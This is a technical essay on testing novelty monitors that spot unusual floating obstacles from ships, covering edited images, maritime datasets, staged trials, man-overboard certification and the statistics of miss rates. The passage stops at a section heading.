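$$\frac{\text{height of the object in pixels}}{\text{gap from its waterline to the horizon in pixels}} = \frac{H}{h}$$

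With the camera 5 metres up, a container that stands half a metre above the surface should fill a tenth of the gap between its waterline and the horizon at any distance. For the camera in the earlier example, a container at 173 metres is 5 pixels high and sits 48 pixels below the horizon. If an editor makes it 40 pixels high in that position, it will appear to stand about four metres above the water.

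Even when an added object has the correct size and position, editing leaves traces that can extend well beyond the object. Many image generators pass the whole picture through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, which slightly alters every pixel. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested fake-image detection software on real photographs that had gone through this step alone, with nothing added, and the software classified 91% of them as fake. When the editing method left the background untouched, the software did no better than guessing.

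A novelty monitor that compares image features could make the same mistake and flag the editing instead of the container. The monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested is probably less prone to this because it compares one-sentence descriptions, and a sentence about boats and buoys is unlikely to mention altered pixels. It could still detect a hazard more easily if the generator made it too large or too clear.

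As a control for editing artifacts, developers can run ordinary frames through the same editor, adding a common buoy or nothing, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags ten out of ten edited hazards but also eight out of ten edited buoys, its perfect recall is weak evidence that it recognizes unusual objects. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a similar check. Generated objects seemed suspiciously easy to detect, so the researchers inserted plain white and grey ovals to see whether a sharp edge was enough to trigger the detector.

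### Simulating the whole scene

A simulator gives more control over a scene than photography does. It can render the same log at 50, 100 and 200 metres, in calm water and in a swell, with the sun high and low, and then render each scene again without the log. Comparing these pairs isolates the effect of the log on the anomaly score. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) lists a synthetic maritime dataset from 2022 that offers controlled sea conditions, though the dataset is for ordinary detection and tracking.

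A simulated sea is itself unfamiliar to a monitor set up on real footage. If the monitor flags every simulated frame, it has a recall of 100% without distinguishing frames that contain logs from frames that don't. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues say in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* that few researchers use StreetHazards, a simulated set of unusual objects on roads, because of this gap between simulated and real images. Setting the monitor up again on simulated ordinary scenes closes the gap, but the monitor being tested is then different from the one on the ship.

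Image generators can also make complete scenes, but these mostly show what existing datasets already contain. In the generated dataset of *Neptune-X* (2025), 72% of the labelled objects are ships and 1.5% are floating objects (618 in about 11,900 images). Only 2.5% of the images show night scenes.

### Searching recordings: MODS and LaRS

Real recordings have no editing traces or simulated water, but researchers have to search them for unusual scenes. MODS and LaRS, the two best-known collections of obstacles seen from small boats, show how researchers search and what they find.

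Bovcon and colleagues built MODS from eight voyages off the Slovenian coast over seven months. An expert steered the boat, sometimes straight at obstacles, and the researchers chose 94 sequences with 80,828 stereo images in total. They labelled every tenth image, marking 63,579 movable objects. Vessels make up 43% of these and people 0.7%. The rest, including buoys and swans, are in a single class called "other".

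For *LaRS* (2023), Žust, Perš and Kristan labelled 4,006 key frames from lakes, rivers and seas and stored the nine preceding frames with each. They recorded about a third of the key frames themselves, took another third from an earlier training set, and found 897 in online videos by searching for phrases such as "polar kayaking" and "night-time boat ride". They also ran an existing obstacle-segmentation network on the videos and kept frames on which it failed.

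Selecting frames by one model's failures makes the test harder, but mainly for that model and others like it. It also distorts estimates of how often failures occur. If developers used their own monitor to select odd scenes, the test set would contain only objects that the monitor had already noticed, and the monitor's measured miss rate would be close to zero.

Both datasets count false detections as patches in a single image. For segmentation methods, MODS checks whether each connected patch of pixels marked as an obstacle covers a labelled object. A patch on open water that covers none is one false detection. If a patch covers a boat but spreads far beyond it, the extra width can add more. For a patch 300 pixels wide over a boat 100 pixels wide, the rule divides the 200 extra pixels by 1.1 times the boat's width, which gives 1.8, and rounds down to one false detection. Bovcon and colleagues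 report the average per 100 images, both for the whole image and for the zone within 15 metres of the boat carrying the camera.

LaRS counts the obstacle patches that the software predicts on labelled water. The software is not penalized for marking extra objects on a pier, since the boat must avoid the pier anyway. These rules make sense for steering, but neither dataset measures how often a novelty monitor would raise an alarm. Software gets credit for correctly marking a sailing boat, which should not trigger a novelty alarm.

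Most of the obstacles would not be novel to a current vision system either. Boats, ships and buoys make up 82% of the movable objects in LaRS, and "other" and "float" together make up about 5%. Žust and colleagues release 65% of the LaRS frames for training, and these contain the same classes as the test frames. MODS also comes with training images, many of them taken from the same boat as the test images. A network that misses a rowing boat in these tests has therefore made an ordinary error on a familiar class.

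Developers could still build a test set from the 1,044 "other" objects in LaRS. They would have to inspect each one, keep those absent from their own system's training data, and discard those that would not matter to a ship. This would leave a small set of novel objects in real water, though many might be too near the boat or too harmless for a test of a larger ship.

### Photographing real obstacles

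Some researchers film obstacles where they occur. FloW-Img, which Žust and colleagues list among the earlier datasets, has 2,000 images of floating waste on lakes and rivers. Photographs like these contain real reflections and wet surfaces. But people photograph debris that they have noticed, usually by day and from close by, so the set leaves out objects that nobody saw before a collision. Results on calm inland water also give little indication of how well a monitor would detect a log in a swell.

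In *Multi-Modal Obstacle Avoidance in USVs via Anomaly Detection and Cascaded Datasets* (2023), Cvenkel, Ivanovska and colleagues in Ljubljana tried to detect obstacles on a river by learning what the river looks like without any. They used 600 obstacle-free images from June 2021 as examples of ordinary scenes and another 32 images with labelled obstacles to set the threshold. They then tested two anomaly detectors, PaDiM and CS-Flow, on 501 images taken in sunny weather in June and 521 taken in rainy weather in September. For comparison, they ran WaSR, a segmentation network trained on about 1,320 carefully labelled maritime images.

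The table gives rates calculated from their counts, using a careful outline of the water's edge.

| Method | Obstacles missed, June | False detections per image, June | Obstacles missed, September | False detections per image, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 31% | 0.5 | 98% | 0.1 |
| CS-Flow | 1% | 2.9 | 35% | 2.1 |
| WaSR | 0.2% | 0 | 9% | 2.7 |

PaDiM's September result shows why false alarms alone are not enough to judge a monitor. In the rain, it raised almost no alarms. Its false detections fell by more than four fifths, which would have looked like an improvement to a crew that could not count the objects it missed.

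The boundary of the test area also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the careful outline with a straight line across the image, the number of labelled obstacles in June rose from 886 to 1,681. PaDiM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher than CS-Flow's when they used the outline (69% to 55%) but lower when they used the line (66% to 71%).

The study is a limited test of novelty monitors for three reasons. Every obstacle counted as an anomaly, including ordinary boats, which a ship's monitor should treat as familiar. The images with and without obstacles came from different stretches of the river, so a detector could have reacted partly to the location. Cvenkel and colleagues also describe the false negative rate as the probability of running over an obstacle, but they counted obstacles image by image, so a boat missed in one image and detected in the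 next raises the rate even though there is no collision.

The closest successor is the monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested in 2025, which does treat boats as ordinary. They tested it on ten edited hazards, whereas the earlier work used hundreds of images of real obstacles.

### Faults that can affect any test set

Even careful people find it hard to keep ordinary objects out of the "novel" set. Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked 2,597 photographs that earlier annotators had not matched to any known class. The earlier annotators had marked 474 as showing no known class and the rest as uncertain. Of the 474, 197 did contain a known class and only 205 were certainly novel. Two people judged each image separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They left out any image on which the three still disagreed.

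Mislabeling ordinary images as novel can nearly double a good monitor's measured miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of novel objects and almost never flags ordinary ones. If one in ten images in the "novel" set shows only ordinary objects, the measured miss rate is about 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%, or 19%.

Counting many frames of one object as separate cases makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a test set has 180 frames of each of ten containers, and the monitor flags every frame of nine containers and none of the tenth. If the 1,800 frames were independent, the recall of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 91%. But there are only ten containers, and flagging nine of them gives an interval of 55% to 99.7%. MODS has the same structure, since its 63,579 labels come from 94 sequences and many must show the same boats repeatedly.

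Repeated frames also cause problems if some are in the training data and others are in the test set. Žust and colleagues avoided this by keeping all key frames from each sequence in the same part of the dataset. For a novelty test, keeping each voyage in one part is safer, because the same moored barge may appear in several sequences.

The hardest fault to rule out in a test set is that its objects were already in a pretrained model's training data. *OODBench* (2026) points out that most developers of vision-language models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell which objects are new to a model. Models also differ in what they recognize, so *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tests several models on the same pairs of images and concepts and compares which pairs each model recognizes.

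Whether a model's training data included the test objects matters less for some monitors than it might seem. GPT-4o's training data surely included shipping containers, and the monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested benefits because it can name them in its descriptions. Whether an object counts as novel to that monitor depends on its 1,000 stored scenes. The result becomes misleading if the training data included the test photographs themselves, or if the test uses only objects that are common online. A half-sunk log in haze is probably much rarer in the training data than a container in a news photograph. Unpublished photographs taken after the model's release are the best protection.

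### A road dataset with a better design

Road researchers have had similar problems for longer, and the 2025 ISSU dataset by Laskar and colleagues addresses several of them. They criticize earlier road datasets for using mostly clear daylight and nearly empty roads, and for providing no training images from the same setting. All ISSU images come from recordings of Indian traffic. The 3,436 training images contain only known classes. One test set has 980 images from the same sources, and another has 1,140 labelled frames from videos shot with a cheaper dashboard camera. Comparing results on the two test sets shows roughly how a new camera affects a monitor's performance, although the sets also differ in other ways.

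An object counts as an anomaly if it falls outside 19 known classes and lies on the road or within two metres of it. Examples include tyres, animals, ropes and deep potholes. The researchers trained seven annotators and spent two months on the labels. They also labelled the known classes in the test images, so the same images can be used to test whether the vision system handles ordinary objects properly when an unknown one is present.

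The results vary greatly with the conditions. UNO, one of the best methods, flagged 3% of ordinary pixels when it caught 95% of anomalous pixels from familiar sources. At the same recall, it flagged 90% of ordinary pixels with the dashboard camera, and 93% on the first test set when it had learned from European streets instead of Indian ones. The results vary much less when the false positive rate is fixed at 5%, with recalls of 97%, 85% and 79% respectively. The high false positive rates come from the last few anomalous pixels, which UNO could catch only by flagging nearly all the ordinary pixels too.

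Results also varied with lighting and anomaly size, and a single score for the whole dataset would conceal these differences. Another method, RbA, flagged 3% of ordinary pixels by day and 74% in poor light, again when catching 95% of the anomalous ones. For the EAM method, the F1 score per object was 17% for the smallest anomalies, 40% for small ones, 74% for large ones and 68% for the very largest.

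A maritime version could copy most of the design. It would need ordinary training footage from a ship's own cameras, unusual objects filmed with the same cameras, and a second test set filmed from another ship. The water the ship might enter before it could stop would replace the zone around the road.

Two of ISSU's rules would need changing for use at sea. Laskar and colleagues exclude unknown objects that are common, such as auto-rickshaws, so an alarm over one does not count as false. The same rule at sea would exclude gulls, which may cause a large share of the alarms that annoy a crew. They also ignore anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels, which is reasonable in dense traffic, but a ship needs warning at longer range, where a dangerous log may span fewer pixels.

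### The miss rate depends on the mix

Even a test set without any of these faults does not have a single correct miss rate, because the overall figure depends on how many objects of each type it contains. Let $N_k$ be the number of encounters with objects of type $k$, and $m_k$ the fraction of them that the monitor misses. It misses $N_k m_k$ encounters of that type, so the overall miss rate is

$$m = \frac{\sum_k N_k m_k}{\sum_k N_k} = \sum_k w_k m_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{N_k}{\sum_j N_j}$$

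where $w_k$ is the share of encounters that involve type $k$. Suppose a monitor, X, misses 5% of containers and 40% of logs. With equal numbers of each, its miss rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. With one container for every nine logs, it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%. A second invented monitor, Y, misses 20% of containers and 25% of logs.

| Containers to logs | Miss rate, monitor X | Miss rate, monitor Y |
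|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 to 9 | 36.5% | 24.5% |

A supplier could make either monitor look better by choosing the mix of test objects. Y suits a ferry on a river that carries logs every spring, and X suits a ship on a route where most floating objects are lost containers. The owners can't tell this from an overall figure of 22.5%, but they can work it out if the supplier reports each type of object separately and they know roughly what floats on their route.

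Each object type's share of encounters is usually uncertain, and some types will be missing from the test. If untested types make up 10% of encounters and monitor X misses 22.5% of the rest, its overall miss rate could be between 20% and 30%. Adding images of types already in the test, such as containers, won't narrow that range.

Evaluators need to report results separately by object size for the same reason. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* describes the 2026 contest on LaRS, in which detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous. In the workshop's thermal-camera contest, 63% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The same software would have scored better on a test set with fewer small objects.

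Range needs slightly different treatment because a ship approaching an object passes through every shorter distance. The useful figure is the share of objects the monitor has flagged by the time they are a given distance away. Suppose it has flagged 15% of logs by 173 metres and 60% by 50 metres. Its miss rate for logs is then 40% for a boat that needs 50 metres' warning and 85% for the ferry with a remote operator, which needs 173 metres.

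In 2021, Bovcon and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, a common object detector, on the MODS benchmark, counting detections as correct even if the detector misnamed the object. Its F1 score was 0.95 within 15 metres of the boat and 0.18 over the whole image. About 97% of the labelled objects were more than 30 metres away, so the lower score mostly reflects how it performed on distant ones.

Separate figures require many more objects. If a monitor misses one of 20 containers, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0.1% to 25%. Four types of object in three sizes, by day and by night, make 24 combinations, and 20 objects in each would require 480 different objects. Developers who can't find that many could concentrate on the types that are common on the ship's route and hard for the monitor, since those contribute most to the sum. They could mark the other cells of the table as untested.

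## Estimating misses with staged objects

Measuring whether a monitor raises the alarm early enough on a moving ship takes real encounters, because test images can only show whether it responds to an object such as a floating log. A ship has so few of these encounters that evaluators usually have to put the objects in the water themselves. Each staged encounter takes boat time, so they first need to work out how many it takes to support a given miss rate.

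### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a monitor misses each relevant unknown object with probability $m$, and the result of one encounter has no influence on the next. The chance that it misses none of $n$ objects is $(1-m)^n$. After such a clean run, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is the value of $m$ that would have given the run only a 5% chance:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

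For ten encounters, $0.05^{1/10}$ is 0.741, so the miss rate could be as high as 26%. Christensen and colleagues' score of ten out of ten shows only that recall is above about 74%. This limit is one-sided because, for safety, it matters only whether the miss rate could be too high. It applies only to scenes like those ten, which were edited photographs rather than objects in the water.

For long runs the limit is close to $3/n$, by the same rule of three that applies to hours without a false alarm. It takes 59 straight detections to show that recall is above 95%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%.

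If the monitor misses $k$ of the $n$ objects, the limit is the value of $m$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,m^i(1-m)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $i$ misses. One miss in ten encounters lowers the demonstrated recall from 74% to 61%. A longer trial can allow for a few misses, which also makes it fairer to good monitors.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show recall above 95% | Chance that a monitor with a true recall of 98% passes |
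|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The trial with 59 encounters is the cheapest, but it would fail a monitor with 98% recall seven times in ten.

### Why 900 frames of one log are one encounter

These limits assume that the encounters are independent. As with the ten containers earlier, many frames of one object do not count as many encounters. If a floating log stays in view for 15 minutes and the monitor flags all 900 frames, that is one encounter, and with $n = 1$ the formula gives only a lower bound of 5% on recall. Treating the frames as independent would wrongly put the miss rate below 0.4%.

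Passing the same log again on another day adds some information, because the light and the waves have changed, but less than passing a different log would. Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective number of encounters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of passes per object and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two passes of the same object. $\rho$ is 0 if the passes are independent and 1 if every pass repeats the first result. With ten objects, ten passes of each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 100 passes give about as much information as 18 independent ones. A run with no misses would show that recall is above 85%, compared with above 97% if the 100 passes had used 100 different objects.

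Evaluators cannot estimate $\rho$ from a run with no misses, so they have to assume a value. Using more objects and passing each one once or twice is safer.

### Waiting for natural encounters

The hypothetical ship meets one relevant unknown object per 1,000 hours at sea. At 5,000 hours a year, it would need about 12 years to have 59 encounters and about 60 years to have 299.

Twelve ships could collect the 59 encounters in one year, but only if they all ran the same version of the software throughout and somebody noticed every object that the monitor missed. One ship in a river mouth after a flood, with an encounter every 50 hours, would need 2,950 hours, or seven months of its normal schedule. No flood lasts that long, and most of what it carries is wood, so these encounters would provide little data on containers.

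Developers of man-overboard systems would have to wait even longer for enough real incidents. Around 18 to 20 people go overboard from cruise ships in an average year, according to Travel Weekly Asia's *Safety at sea*, and more than 300 cruise ships are in operation, according to Graphene Ventures' *MOBtronic man overboard technology gains key certification* (2025). That is roughly one incident per ship every 16 years, so a single ship would need more than 900 years to have 59 incidents. The industry therefore tests its systems by throwing dummies off ships.

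### What the man-overboard standard requires

ISO 21195:2020, the standard for man-overboard detection, is the best-documented model for a staged trial at sea. Manufacturers describe certification in three phases. The first checks the documents and design, and the second tests a sensor in a controlled environment. In the third, the manufacturer installs the whole system on a working ship, where testers measure both detection and false alarms over a long period.

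Under the ISO standard, manufacturers may run the tests themselves if an accredited laboratory or a classification society approves them. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, set technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them.

Travel Weekly Asia reports that a system must detect at least 95% of falls and raise no more than one false alarm a day on average. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Sea change in overboard recovery* gives the same figures, and the manufacturer MARSS also gives 95%. These accounts are second-hand, and the size of a trial depends on the exact minimum. Demonstrating 95% takes 59 straight detections, whereas 90% would take only 29.

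Setting both limits together prevents a supplier from cheating by passing a detection test with a very low threshold and a false-alarm test with a very high one. If the dummies fall during the same months in which false alarms are counted, and nobody changes the settings, one threshold has to satisfy both requirements.

ISO also requires a way to start an alarm by hand for a drill, and the system must label it as a drill. A novelty trial needs the same label to keep alarms over staged objects out of the ship's ordinary alarm statistics. Crews can also start an alarm by hand if they review the video and find a fall that the system missed.

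### The MARSS and Zelim trials

MARSS reports the detection results of its Mediterranean trial, the third phase of its certification, in Marine Business News' *MARSS successfully completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection*. While MARSS was counting false alarms, it and an unnamed classification body also staged more than 100 launches. They varied the position around the ship, distance from the hull, fall speed and time of day, and the system detected every launch.

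If we take the number of launches as exactly 100, the recall is above 97% at 95% confidence. Launches made within the same hour share the same light and sea, so they are not fully independent. The trial would still support a recall of 95% if the 100 launches were equivalent to only 59 independent ones. The false-alarm rate of 0.45 a day is less certain because, as calculated earlier, its upper limit could exceed one a day if the alarms came in a few large bursts.

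Zelim tested its system for 90 days in winter on the cruise ship *Ambition*, and Lloyd's Register certified it in April 2026. In an announcement carried by The Maritime Executive, Zelim reports that the system detected 97% of simulated falls. It does not give the number of falls, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. The table shows what one could conclude from a 97% detection rate for three possible numbers of falls.

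| Simulated falls | Detected | Recall demonstrated at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | Above 85% |
| 100 | 97 | Above 92% |
| 300 | 291 | Above 94.8% |

Even 300 falls would narrowly fail to show that the system's true recall is above 95%. The system may well be that good, and a certifier may only require it to detect at least 95% of the falls in the test. But under that rule, a pass is stronger evidence when the test includes more falls. A system with a true recall of 90% would pass a test of 20 falls 39% of the time, but a test of 100 falls only 6% of the time.

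Zelim puts its false-alarm rate at less than one a day, and its chief executive calls the rate "considerably lower" than the limit. New Atlas' *New vision system trims the terror of "man overboard"* instead reports one false alarm per day. The difference matters in a 90-day trial. If the system had raised 89 false alarms, the observed rate would be just under one a day, but the Poisson interval would be 0.79 to 1.22. Showing at 95% confidence that the long-run rate is below one a day would require at most 74 false alarms.

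All these results come from the companies that sell the systems. Lloyd's Register confirms that it independently assessed Zelim's system, which is better evidence than a press release alone, but the percentages are Zelim's. Companies rarely announce failed trials, so the published results are probably better than the average for all the systems that manufacturers have tested. The two detection rates also don't show which product is better, because the ships, seasons and numbers of falls were different.

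### How well a dummy represents the real thing

A dummy is useful only if the system responds to it as it would to a person. Nikolov, Liu and Moeslund checked this for thermal cameras overlooking a harbour in *Imitating Emergencies* (2022). They dressed an inflatable rubber doll in winter clothes, strapped two-kilogram weights to its wrists and ankles, and poured hot water over it to make it look warm. In freezing weather the doll cooled by 0.12 °C a second, which left three to four minutes for each fall.

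The researchers compared the doll's temperature with that of 11 volunteers and its movement with that of real people falling. They then used an object detector trained on real people to analyze footage of the doll and of people. The detector's average confidence was 0.730 for the doll and 0.761 for people, and they concluded that doll footage can substitute for footage of people.

That is good evidence that the doll looks human to this detector, but average confidence doesn't show how often the system misses a fall. If the system raises an alarm only when confidence is above 0.75, a small difference in confidence could turn many detections into misses. A better check would compare the share of doll falls that set off the alarm with the share of human falls that do.

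Nikolov and colleagues could make their comparison because they knew what the doll had to imitate. People differ in size, clothing and how they fall, but within limits a tester can measure and cover. The standard's minimum height still excludes small children, and New Atlas reports that Zelim had its system tested separately on children and infants.

A novelty monitor has no equivalent of the doll. A staged log can stand in for other logs, but not for a container, an ice sheet or an object nobody has thought of. A developer could stage 299 different logs without a miss and show a recall above 99% for logs, but the overall miss rate would still depend on everything else that floats on the route.

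ISO became more cautious about generalizing. Its 2018 specification covered "a wide variety of incident profiles", but the 2020 standard drops that phrase and provides a way to verify performance with a manikin of one specified size in a fixed range of conditions.

A floating obstacle's position is also much less predictable than that of a person falling overboard. ISO requires the man-overboard detection zone to surround the ship and extend at least 8 metres from its side, so sensors can watch a narrow strip in which a person appears at a predictable size and always moves downwards. An unknown obstacle may be anywhere ahead of the ship, often hundreds of metres away, where it covers a few pixels and hardly moves. According to IASARC's *Disney Overboard Case and Man Overboard Detection Technology*, the standard does not require the system to keep tracking a person in the water. A certificate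 for detecting falls is therefore very weak evidence that a system can find something already afloat.

The method applies to novelty trials better than the results do. Novelty trials can also stage encounters on a working ship, use an outside witness, and count false alarms over a long period at the same settings, but they need to choose the objects differently.

### Choosing objects that the developers have not seen

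Developers of a man-overboard system can reasonably train it on dummies, since dummies resemble the people it must detect. But if developers of a novelty monitor know that the trial will use a blue barrel and a wooden pallet, they can add pallets to their own tests and adjust the threshold until the monitor detects them. The trial would then measure how well the monitor detects pallets rather than how well it detects novel objects.

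An outside team should choose the objects and keep the list secret until the developers have frozen the software. The team can compile a catalogue from harbour clean-up records, collision reports and coastguard warnings about debris, then draw types of object from it at random. After the trial, it can search the training data and the monitor's record of ordinary scenes for similar objects, and exclude any staged object that has a match, under a rule written before the trial. Once the developers have seen the objects, they can't be used for a fair test of the next version.

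A random draw also allows a limited claim about types that were not in the trial. Suppose the team draws 12 types at random from a large catalogue and the monitor detects all 12. The formula for clean runs, with types in place of encounters, then gives an upper limit of 22% on the share of types in the catalogue that the monitor would miss under similar conditions. Passing the same log 12 times would not support this claim. The limit does not cover types missing from the catalogue.

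Staged objects must also float like real ones. A waterlogged log that is 97% as dense as the water has only 3% of its volume above the surface. A foam copy would sit almost entirely above the water, where it would be easy to spot on camera. The team can add ballast until the copy floats at the right height, and should wet its surface, because wet wood looks darker and glints more in the sun.

A ship cannot safely steer at a heavy object, such as a steel container, to test the alarm. It can pass to one side, but the object then moves towards the edge of the image as the ship approaches. The team could use a soft replica, or mount the ship's camera at its usual height on a small workboat. A burning ship can't be staged safely in any of these ways, so the team has to leave its line in the results blank.

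### Random conditions

A trial team that picks its own times will tend to go out on calm mornings, when objects in the water are easiest to handle. To avoid this, the team can randomize the time of day, the heading relative to the sun and the distance at which the ship will pass the object. It can't choose the sea state, but it can spread the trial over the year and record the waves at each encounter.

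If one pass takes 20 minutes, including the time to put the object in the water and turn the ship, 93 passes take 31 hours, compared with 93,000 hours for natural encounters on the hypothetical ship. The team could finish in a week, but it would then have tested the monitor only in that week's weather. Three passes on each of 31 days scattered through the year would cost more in travel but give much better evidence.

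Every approach should begin before the object could be visible and continue until the ship has passed it. If the team records the distance at the first correct alarm, it can later calculate the miss rate for any speed and response time. In the earlier example, an alarm at 100 metres would be early enough for the ferry that stops automatically, which needs about 75 metres, but too late for the one with a remote operator, which needs 173.

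### Blind timing and empty passes

People behave differently when they know a test is about to begin. An operator who expects a floating log at ten o'clock will probably respond to the alarm faster than one who has been watching empty water for three hours. A reviewer who knows the log was there may also count an alarm triggered by a wave as a detection of the log.

Christensen and colleagues staged a hazard, a diver's flag on a blue buoy, in a small study of how people take over a vessel from shore. Five participants acted as captains supervising a fleet of ferries. The researchers told them that an anomaly would occur and that they should take control, but not what the hazard would be. All five took over safely and steered the boat to the nearest dock. The result is encouraging for the interface, but a trial of a full system would also need to hide whether anything was going to happen.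 Even for operators in that setting, five successes out of five show only that the success rate is above 55%.

Hiding the timing is easier if some passes have no object. The support boat goes out, stops and leaves exactly as usual, but puts nothing in the water. Neither the operator nor the person who reviews the alarms knows which passes are empty. These passes also show whether the monitor is responding to the support boat or its wake rather than to the object.

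The empty passes make it possible to correct for lucky alarms. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm during 54 of 60 passes with an object and 12 of 60 without one. Its apparent recall is 90%, but a chance alarm occurs in 20% of passes. If chance alarms are equally common when an object is present, the corrected recall is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 87.5\%$$

If the alarms show which object caused them, a reviewer can remove most of the lucky ones directly, and the correction matters less.

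### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first pass, the team should write down the software version, the threshold, the number of encounters and the closest distance to the object at which an alarm still counts. The harm from changing the number of encounters is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the team plans 59 encounters and has one miss, so it extends the trial to 93, where one miss is allowed. After a second miss, it extends the trial again to 124. A monitor with a true recall of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these trials if the length is fixed in advance, but a 9% chance if the team can extend the trial in this way.

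Decisions about which passes to exclude can distort the estimate even more. Some exclusions are legitimate, for example if the object sinks or the camera loses power. But suppose the monitor misses three of 60 objects, and the team reviews only those three passes and decides that swell hid two of the objects. Excluding those two passes lowers the upper limit on the miss rate from 12.4% to 7.9%. The same swell may have hidden some of the detected objects for just as long, but the team did not exclude those passes. A person who has not seen the monitor's output should therefore apply the visibility rule to every pass, and the team should publish the results with and without the excluded passes.

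## Finding misses in ordinary voyage footage

Ordinary voyages include objects that nobody would think to stage. Evaluators can look for the monitor's misses by comparing it with a second observer watching the same water, or by reviewing a sample of the footage it did not flag.

### Whale detection on the *Polarstern*

The best-documented comparison with a second observer comes from whale detection. For *Automatic Round-the-Clock Detection of Whales for Mitigation from Underwater Noise Impacts* (2013), Zitterbart, Kindermann and colleagues mounted a thermal camera 28.5 metres above the sea on the German research ship *Polarstern*. The camera scanned the full horizon five times a second, and software searched the images for blows, the plumes of whales' warm breath at the surface. The system ran for 280 days on seven expeditions to the Arctic and the Southern Ocean. The system is now old, but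 the design of the comparison would suit any monitor.

The software used a detector to pick out sudden local changes in heat and a classifier to sort them into blows and everything else. On test clips from the same whale encounters as the training clips, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.98. Zitterbart and colleagues thought this was probably too high, so they also tested it on 1,074 independent clips, some of them from another expedition. On these, the AUROC was 0.98 by night and 0.90 by day, when glare probably interfered with classification. These figures exclude blows that the detector missed, so the researchers also compared the whole system with trained human observers.

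On a 31-day voyage from Cape Town to Antarctica and back, observers watched from the bridge for 299 hours and logged 34 encounters with whales. Three were unusable because the camera was not working, and five because the log gave no precise time. The system detected 24 of the remaining 26, counting a detection within ten minutes of the sighting as a match. One miss came in strong wind among many small blocks of floating ice, which probably raised the detector's threshold. The other was a blue whale that surfaced right in front of the ship, probably too close to be in the camera's field of view. The observed miss rate is 8%, but with only 26 encounters the upper 95% limit is 22%.

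The researchers then counted individual blows during two periods of about an hour on a different expedition. Observers recorded the times of 303 blows to the nearest second, and the system detected 82% of them. The observers saw about 63% of the blows that the system detected. The system raised about six false alerts an hour, often triggered by birds.

Those false alerts were spread very unevenly across watches. On the Antarctic voyage, 45% of two-hour watches had none, while up to 10% had 30 or more. If false alerts had occurred independently at an average of six an hour, only about one watch in 160,000 would have had none. A short trial could therefore have measured almost any false-alarm rate.

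### Estimating what neither observer detected

The observers' log can't include blows that both they and the system missed. Ecologists estimate such unseen cases with the Lincoln-Petersen method, which they developed to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them. Let $n_1$ be the number of events that the observers logged, $n_2$ the number that the system detected, and $m$ the number in both lists. If the observers' list is a fair sample of all $N$ events, the system's recall on that list, $m/n_1$, is also its recall on the rest. Then $n_2 = N m/n_1$, and so

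$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

On the *Polarstern*, $n_1$ was 303 and $m$ was 82% of that, or 248. If those 248 blows were 63% of the system's detections, $n_2$ was about 394. The estimated total is 303 × 394 / 248, or about 480 blows.

| | Observers logged it | Observers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System detected it | 248 | 146 | 394 |
| System missed it | 55 | about 32 | about 87 |
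| Total | 303 | about 178 | about 481 |

The system's estimated miss rate is 87 out of 481 blows, or 18%. Dividing the 55 known misses by the 449 known blows would give only 12%, because that leaves out the estimated 32 blows in neither list.

The total of 480 is only an illustration, because the published figures aren't quite consistent. Zitterbart and colleagues also report that the system detected 2.1 times as many blows as the observers, which would be about 636 instead of 394. Their matching rule may explain the difference. When several blows came within one second, the observers could record only one, so the researchers credited the observers with all the system's detections in that second. Dividing 636 by the recall of 82% gives a total of about 776. The estimated miss rate is 18% either way, because it depends only on the share of the observers' blows that the system also detected.

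The method assumes that the two observers work independently, that all events are equally detectable, and that the evaluator matches the lists correctly. A ship's crew can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose a ship passes 50 unknown objects. The monitor detects 25, and an officer working alone would notice 20, including ten of the monitor's 25. The monitor's estimated recall is then ten out of 20, or 50%, which is correct. But if the officer looks up at every alarm and logs the object that caused it, the officer's list grows to 35 objects, including all 25 that the monitor detected, and the estimated recall rises to 71%.

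Observers can avoid this by keeping their own sightings from the crew. Oedekoven and Thomas (2022), in *Effectiveness of Navy lookout teams in detecting marine mammals*, analysed 27 voyages on which civilian observers tested the lookouts of US Navy ships. The civilians heard about every animal the lookouts reported, but did not reveal their own sightings unless the ship was about to get dangerously close to an animal. A trial of a novelty monitor would need the same exception for danger. The second observer can log the sighting and the time before warning the bridge.

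Matching alarms to sightings also needs care, because a false alarm can coincide with a sighting by chance. Evaluators need the direction and distance of each detection, or at least the image that triggered the alarm, to tell whether the alarm and the sighting were of the same object.

### What later thermal trials found

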